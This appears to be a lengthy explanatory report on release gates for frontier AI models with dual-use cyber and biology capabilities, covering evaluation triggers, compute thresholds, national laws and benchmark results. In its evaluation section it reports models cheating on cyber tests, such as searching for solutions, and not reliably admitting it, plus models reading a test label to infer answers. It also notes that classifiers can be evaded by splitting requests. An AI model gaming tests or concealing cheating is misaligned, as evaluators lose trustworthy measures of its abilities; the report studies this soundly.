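# Evaluation and release decisions for AI models with dual-use capabilities

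## What is a release gate, and why are dual-use capabilities gated?

A release gate is a checkpoint where an AI model, or a single response from one, must meet a stated condition before it can proceed. Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best available, place these gates between training and public use. They do so mainly because of dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. Developers focus most on two of these, finding software flaws and advising on dangerous biology. Developers, and increasingly governments, test models for dual-use capabilities before release and use the results to help decide what happens next.

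*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as covering whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. A developer can withhold a model, open it to a few approved users, or sell access to everyone and block certain requests.

### One answer, two uses

Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a web browser and asks whether it contains a security flaw. A good answer points to the faulty line, explains how to reach it and includes a short program that triggers the failure. The browser's maintainers need all of this. The location lets them write a patch, and the program helps them tell a real flaw from a false alarm more easily. The same answer gives attackers much of what they need to break into the browsers of users who haven't installed the patch.

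For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the same model attack already patched flaws in an older version, and it wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) 181 times. Its predecessor succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained the model to write exploits. That skill came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching, so a developer has no obvious way to remove the ability to write exploits and keep the ability to patch.

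Users who haven't installed a patch remain at risk after it is published, because attackers can learn from the announcement where the flaw is. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos can turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours instead of weeks, which leaves users less time to update.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, gives an example from biology in which a user asks a model to explain the key weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies. The answer could help a health official fix those weaknesses or help an attacker exploit one, and the model can't determine from the question which of them is asking. Help with failed laboratory procedures is also dual-use, and models are already good at providing it. In one study that the report cites, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain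 experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

Cybersecurity and biology differ in how much work remains between a model's answer and the harm. An exploit is software that an attacker can run immediately. A would-be bioweapon maker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, so some experts doubt that good advice helps a novice much. But defenders in biology have nothing as quick as a software patch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) notes that vaccines and other defences against novel agents are much weaker or do not exist.

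Refusing every request that touches these subjects would also turn away the maintainer and the health official. Gates are a middle option between refusal and open access, and they can also give defenders time. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they acknowledge that attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release carelessly. Giving defenders the model early lets them fix the most important systems. This head start lasts only until someone else releases a model of similar ability, so the case for a gate depends partly on what competitors do.

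### From training to published weights

A developer may release a model in stages, and the first gate can come before training has finished. A model consists of its weights, a large file of learned numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Anthropic (2023), in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, called the dangers of merely possessing a powerful model "containment risks" and promised to pause training if the model's abilities outpaced the company's security. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, regardless of plans for release. At this stage the developer can still delete every copy of the model, unless someone has stolen one.

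The next gate is internal use, when the developer's own staff begin to use the model. It is easy to overlook because the model is not yet on sale. Anthropic's 2023 policy applied its deployment measures to internal use as well. An employee may have bad intentions, or an intruder may control an employee's account. The developer can switch the model off at any time but cannot as easily undo what the model has already done, such as writing code that now runs in the company's systems.

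The developer then gives access to vetted partners, perhaps a few dozen security firms and research laboratories. The gate at this stage is a check on who they are and what they want the model for. If a partner misuses the model, the developer can close the account, but the partner keeps every exploit and protocol the model has already produced.

The next stage is general access, in which the developer still runs the model on its own computers and can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is harder by this stage, though, because customers have built products on the model. Jailbreaks (ways of prompting the model past its safeguards) also circulate among users. The developer loses its control if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned publication of the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days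 later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

Some developers go on to publish the weights. Researchers can then study and adapt the model freely, but so can attackers, who can also remove its safeguards and run it offline, where no provider sees their requests. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a warning or a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies. The gate before publication therefore has to cover everything a hostile user might later train the model to do.

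### The parts of a gate

A complete gate has six parts: a trigger, an evaluation, a comparison with a threshold, safeguards, a decision and a record. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

The trigger is the fact or event, such as a planned launch, that makes an evaluation obligatory. The evaluation then measures what the model can do. In one test, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at TLO, a multi-step cyberattack exercise. OpenAI compared its results with a capability threshold it had set in advance and classified the model as "High". That classification called for safeguards, and the company added protections and opened a Trusted Access programme.

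People make the release decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The record of the decision contains the evidence and the reasons for it. For GPT-5.5, the public part of that record was a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.

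Setting the threshold before the test matters because a developer that sets it afterwards can fit it to the result. Without a threshold, nobody has to act on even a striking result. Mythos Preview completed the same exercise six times in ten, but this triggered no formal protocol because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The company chose to restrict the model anyway, but different management could have chosen not to.

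Company policies often omit part of a release gate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve policies. All twelve promise safeguards at deployment, and nine describe capability thresholds. Only seven address elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. This gap seems the most troubling, since a weak test can make a capable model appear to fall below an otherwise sound threshold.

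### What a gate measures and where it acts

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when its safeguards are absent or bypassed. A safeguard evaluation tests how well those safeguards prevent misuse. Developers need both. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, they learn little about what it can do without safeguards, and someone who steals the model and removes them will get that capability. But developers can't determine from a capability evaluation alone whether the public version is safe to release.

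Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI ran the same evaluations on two versions of each model, one before mitigation and one after. The score before mitigation guided security against theft. Only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation could be released, and only those that scored "high" or below could be developed further. OpenAI later split this work into separate Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports.

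Capability thresholds and risk thresholds also come apart. A capability threshold describes an ability. One of Anthropic's, as METR quotes it, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. Roughly,

expected harm = number of attempts × added chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

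As a made-up example, suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 attackers can use it, the expected number of additional successes is 0.1. If vetting leaves only one attacker with access, that number falls to 0.0001. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, so a capability threshold would lead to the same decision, but a risk threshold might allow release only with vetting. People ultimately care about risk, but it is much harder to estimate than capability because nobody has a good count of the attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike rules in aviation or nuclear power.

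How much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with, and the right comparison is disputed. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model under test scored at or below other open-source models on virology and pathogen questions, but roughly level with human experts. It therefore adds little compared with the other models, but looks worrying when compared with the experts. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured risk against search engines and textbooks and explicitly excluded other companies' language models, because each developer could otherwise excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, in a "race to the bottom". On the other hand, withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have an equivalent. Both arguments have merit, and the choice of comparison can change the outcome of a gate even when the test results stay the same.

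Finally, a gate may act on a whole model or on a single response. Gates on a whole model are used a few times in its life, with weeks for people to deliberate. Gates on responses operate on every request, usually through a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels prompts or answers and can block them. Anthropic already used one in 2023. A developer may approve a capable model for general access only because it trusts the classifier to stop the worst requests. But the classifier checks one fragment at a time, so users can get around it by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Once the weights are public, users can also run the model without the classifier.

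### Who takes part

Developers run most of the tests and usually decide whether to release the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the department had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models by agreement with their developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. Outside evaluators such as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio also design or run tests, and OpenAI used 350 of SecureBio's virology questions for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

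### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

The practice began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version. The model wrote coherent paragraphs of text and now looks harmless. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave fear of malicious applications as the reason for withholding it. Over nine months, OpenAI released four increasingly large versions, starting with one much smaller than the full model, while it and outside partners studied the effects. In a staged release like this one, a developer opens a system gradually and looks for harm between stages.

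The research found some grounds for concern. A partner institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. But readers gave that model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the full weights in November. It is unclear whether the caution was needed, since the delay may have prevented some misuse and others had released larger models in the meantime. OpenAI weighed the findings as they came in, without committing beforehand to keep the model closed if it found a particular result. Later gates added such a commitment.

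Developers began making such commitments in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state the level of capability its current protections could handle and the point at which it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic published the first such policy from a major AI company that September, and OpenAI followed in December. METR expected wide adoption to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly, but never thought voluntary promises would be enough. Meanwhile, the US government had begun to ask for evaluations and reports under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

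At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to a common set of commitments. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Four more companies later joined the original 16, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Until then, companies had largely managed release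 gates themselves, but government involvement grew sharply in 2026.

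## What sets off an evaluation before release?

A trigger for evaluation may be a fact about the model, such as the computing power used to train it or an ability it has shown, or a fact about the company, such as its revenue. It may also be an event: a modification, the passing of six months, a new tool, a wider group of users or a public launch.

Legislators have mostly chosen triggers that they can check without testing the model, such as computing power and revenue. Company policies depend more on how much a model has changed since its last tests. Many legal triggers require a developer only to publish a document or notify an authority, not to test the model.

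### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. A common rule gives an estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

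Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, FLOP.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

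The same model would need about eight times as much training compute to fall under the American state laws. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 167 trillion tokens. New York and Illinois set the same threshold in almost the same words. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold to a decree, which also sets it at 10^26 and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people's lives, safety and rights.

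A compute trigger is useful because it can apply before there is a model to test. A developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before training starts. California's definition of a frontier developer, for example, includes a company that has only begun training but intends to exceed the compute threshold.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only loosely related to ability, and not at all to subject matter. If the developer in the example had stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU presumption would not have applied, even though the model would have been almost as capable.

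Specialised models can fall outside the rules altogether. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its guidelines exclude a model that only plays chess or only predicts the weather, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, a model that generates only DNA sequences would probably be excluded too, although it might matter a great deal for biological weapons.

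### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set a separate threshold for biological models. It also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by learning to predict parts of that data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

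Nobody can apply such a definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order set provisional thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote better ones. A developer had to report to the government if it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than language models and can be useful to a weapon maker even at that size.

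The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of the weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not create a power to block a release. President Trump rescinded the order with Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The state laws kept the 10^26 figure and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", but not the biological threshold. They cover only models with broad training data and general uses, so a specialised biology model would probably trigger none of them.

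### Developer revenue

California, New York and Illinois add a second test, based on revenue. A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

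The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, and counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the duty by moving its model into a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, sell nothing, train a model above the compute threshold and still have no duty to publish a risk assessment. And a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in March does not count as large until the following January. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

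The first version of New York's law would have covered this start-up. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses revenue instead of spending. Officials can check revenue more easily, although spending on compute is more closely related to the risk. California still has to decide which companies to include, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that lists this among the decisions the state faces in carrying out its law.

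### Measured capability

A trigger based on ability would catch a small, cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. The current US federal order, Executive Order 14409, uses this kind of trigger. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one that does well enough on a classified test of its cyber abilities, so it misses a model that is dangerous only for its abilities in biology. Participation is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

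Someone also has to evaluate the model to find out whether an evaluation is due. The EU deals with this circularity in two ways.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But the panel needs evidence, and before release the developer usually holds most of it. Designation therefore seems more likely after release than before.

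The other way is to run light tests often and more thorough ones only when needed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, has developers choose "trigger points" during development and justify the choice. They may define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available to the model when it runs, or the tools it can use. At each point they run lighter evaluations, which can be automated. If the results are worrying, they carry out a broader assessment or a full one.

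A weak automated test could miss an ability and so fail to set off a deeper evaluation. The Code limits the consequences by requiring a full assessment before the model goes on the market, whatever the lighter tests found. But by then the developer's own staff may have used the model for months.

### Changes to a model already tested

Developers usually change a model after releasing it, for example by training it further, connecting it to a web browser or letting it reason for longer. Under the Code, a developer must update its report if such a change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. If the developer makes the change deliberately and plans to release it, it must complete the full assessment before the release.

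The state laws also require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". None of the three laws defines "substantially". Instead, each large developer explains in its framework how it decides. This lets the test change as the technology does, but it also lets a company make a long series of small updates without ever calling one substantial.

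Changes made by someone other than the original developer are harder to catch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the model in the example. The threshold is deliberately high, and few companies will ever use that much compute to adapt a model. But removing a published model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the modification that matters most for misuse usually falls below the threshold.

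Time is a useful trigger because abilities can come to light without any single event, as users discover better prompts and researchers build better tests. Under the Code, developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. California has large developers send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the interval applies to the notification, not the assessment. A fixed interval takes no judgement to apply, but it can be too slow, since a company can update a model several times in six months.

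Wider access changes the risk even when the model stays the same. The Code lists user access among its possible trigger points. The state laws handle wider access less well, because they count a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Suppose a developer gives fifty security firms a model to use in their daily work and publishes its report, then opens the unchanged model to everyone six months later. The laws do not appear to require a second report, because the model is neither new nor modified, even though far more people could now use it in an attack.

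### Triggers in company policies

Developers have tried to measure change more directly. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for improvements in training methods, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's 2023 framework was stricter during training, requiring tests at every twofold increase. Between 10^25 and 10^26 effective FLOP, OpenAI's rule would require three tests, while Anthropic's would require one in addition to the three-monthly tests.

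Anthropic's October 2024 revision replaced this schedule with a test of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had fully assessed. A model met this test after a fourfold increase in effective compute in risk-relevant areas, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and important changes in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it or publication of the weights. This last trigger covers the wider access that the state laws leave out.

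Testing a model when its capabilities jump focuses effort where something has changed, but someone at the company has to notice the jump. Testing at fixed intervals catches changes that staff miss, though some of the tests will be unnecessary, so the two triggers work best together. Both are hard to write into law. An outsider can estimate raw compute from the hardware and training time, but effective compute also depends on how much the developer's methods have improved, which only the developer knows.

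### Offering a service to the public

China's main trigger is public launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rule has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers small companies and small models. It does not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad. A tool for finding software flaws that is sold to a few firms might not require an assessment, because the trigger depends on influence over the public rather than the capacity to do damage.

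The EU's equivalent, "placing on the market", covers access through an interface, a download or a cloud service. It can also cover internal use, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is out of scope.

### The legal triggers compared

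The table separates the duty to evaluate from the duty to publish or notify. "Indirect" means the law requires large developers to write and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but does not prescribe a test.

| Regime | Trigger | Duty to evaluate | Duty to publish or notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Yes | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
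| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Trigger points chosen by the developer; market launch; material changes | Light tests at trigger points; full assessment before launch and before releasing a material change | Report to the AI Office by launch, with limited delays allowed; six-monthly updates for the most capable models |
| California | Compute above 10^26, and deployment of a new or substantially modified model; revenue above $500 million adds duties | Indirect | Public report before or at deployment |
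| New York (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Indirect | Same report; large developers also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model in the state |
| Illinois (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Indirect, with the framework due from 2028 | Same report; disclosure statement from 2027 |
| South Korea | Compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on technology and impact | Yes, throughout the system's life | Submit results to the science ministry |
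| China | Public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Yes, a security assessment | Register the algorithm |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Compute above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | No general duty | Report plans, security and test results to the government |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act delays the framework and an annual audit until 2028 but sets no later date for the reporting duty, so that duty appears to start in 2027. In its first year, the law will therefore mostly require paperwork about models and their developers.

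### The dispute over compute thresholds

Compute was a better guide to a model's ability when developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. Three other ways of improving models have weakened the connection between compute and ability.

The EU and the American states count compute from later training towards the total, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. But an operation used to practise programming may add much more to a model's hacking ability than one used to read web pages. If the developer in the example used another 10% of compute on such practice, the total would rise only to 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP, still far below California's threshold, but the model might be much more dangerous.

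Distillation is a greater problem because a developer can use a large model's answers to train a small one, which acquires much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines add the original model's compute to the distilled model's, so a distilled version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. This rule is easy to apply when a company distils its own model, but a company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used. New York's original law avoided this calculation by covering distilled versions of frontier models if the distilled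 version's compute cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition omits distilled models.

The third is heavy computation at the time of use. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the one that works. In the cyberattack exercise described earlier, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten. If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The training compute is the same whether the attacker makes one attempt or ten. Among the rules in the table, only the Code of Practice explicitly treats computation at the time of use as a possible trigger.

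The most common complaint in Europe is that the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Code assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the classification. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold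 a looming test*.

A higher threshold would exempt many unremarkable models, but it would also miss even more of the small, efficient models, so no single threshold can fix both errors.

Regulators still use training compute as a first filter because the alternatives work less well. Abilities are too varied to list in advance, and a score on any one test depends on how hard the tester tried to bring out the ability. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability, but values it because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can make the estimate before training, without running any dangerous test, and poor performance by the model does not lower it.

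That argument supports using compute to decide who must test, but it gives little reason to treat a model below the threshold as safe. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it. California's law has no such exceptions. Instead, beginning by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three, so California will probably keep some form of compute threshold even if the number changes.

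## What do the evaluations measure, and how far can their results be trusted?

The tests required once a trigger applies range from exam questions, which a computer can mark in minutes, to attacks on real products and experiments with human volunteers. Between these are attacks on practice software and simulated company networks. The more realistic tests cost much more, so testers run fewer of them. Many recent examples come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the most capable model the company had broadly released by then.

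### Question sets

Biology tests rely heavily on written questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI believes that hands-on skill and troubleshooting are among the main things a novice lacks, so it tests whether a model can supply them. In the largest of its four question sets, each question describes an experiment and lists several statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A group of 36 virologists averaged only 22.1%.

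OpenAI compares the model with experts on each set. The expert score used for comparison is usually one that only about one in five experts exceeds, but for tacit knowledge it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Question set | Questions | Expert bar | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
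| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters most for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60. It refused or only partly answered another 16 questions, and OpenAI's adjustment counts those as right, which raises the score from well below the bar to above it. This is deliberately pessimistic, since some of the missing answers might have been wrong. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out all 16 here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Testers can avoid having to adjust for refusals by using a version of the model that does not refuse, as OpenAI did in its hardest biology tests.

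Those tests measure abilities that would help an expert, such as predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does. They use unpublished measurements, so the model can't have memorised the answers. On the protein test, Astra's predictions explained about 40% of the variation in the results, against a threshold of 60%. Although the score is objective, the threshold is largely a judgement, which OpenAI made after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI acknowledges that setting a threshold is difficult.

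Question sets also become less useful over time. OpenAI may retire two of the four in the table because it suspects that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. It is retiring another biology test partly because some interim versions of the model used a label in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect.

### Agent tasks and simulated networks

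In cyber tests, the model more often gets tools and a goal, then works through many steps by itself. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each stage of an attack and full credit for running its own code on the target. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

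OpenAI thinks this score may be too high because the training data may have included public descriptions of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different known flaw from memory instead. The company therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives Astra's score on this version as 39.0%, compared with 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder and the two versions may use different criteria for success. But the 39.0% score is probably the better guide to how well the model could exploit newly disclosed flaws.

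Cheating can inflate scores too. Every model covered by UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to break the rules of a cyber exercise, for example by searching the internet for the solution. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so UK AISI's staff read the records of test runs before publishing capability scores. They know of no successful cheating in their published results, but they can't rule out having missed some.

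UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks containing a chain of weaknesses. One is TLO ("The Last Ones"), the exercise mentioned earlier, which imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed TLO six times in ten was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did three times in ten. GPT-5.5 completed TLO three times in ten, one more than in the result quoted earlier.

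Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are consistent with any true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with any rate between about 26% and 88%. These results alone therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. On a separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder describes as within the margin of error.

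AISI points out that the simulated networks also lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. The model starts with access to the network. Completing a simulation therefore shows that a model can take over a small, undefended network once it is inside, but not that it could take over a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

Some cyber tests are now too easy to show the limits of a model's ability. UK AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but nobody can tell by how much, because they succeeded in almost every attempt at the six longest tasks, and even the longest would take an expert only 12 hours.

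### Expert-led attacks on real software

OpenAI reports that its security experts had Astra attack two harder targets in a laboratory, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra also broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours, going from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

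OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, partly because of these results. Earlier in the year, the company had found that GPT-5.6 could discover flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack by itself, according to the model's system card.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reached a less alarming result with Astra. The model solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. The difference from OpenAI's results may come from the choice of targets or from the test conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. Astra's successful attacks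 in OpenAI's tests still show that the ability exists, despite its failures in Irregular's.

### A laboratory trial with novices

None of these tests shows how much better a person would do with the model than without it. To measure this difference, called uplift, researchers give some people a model and others only the internet.

The uplift can be large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices got about 5% of the biology tasks right with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

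The largest public trial in a physical laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone first received safety training and four hours of training in using AI models.

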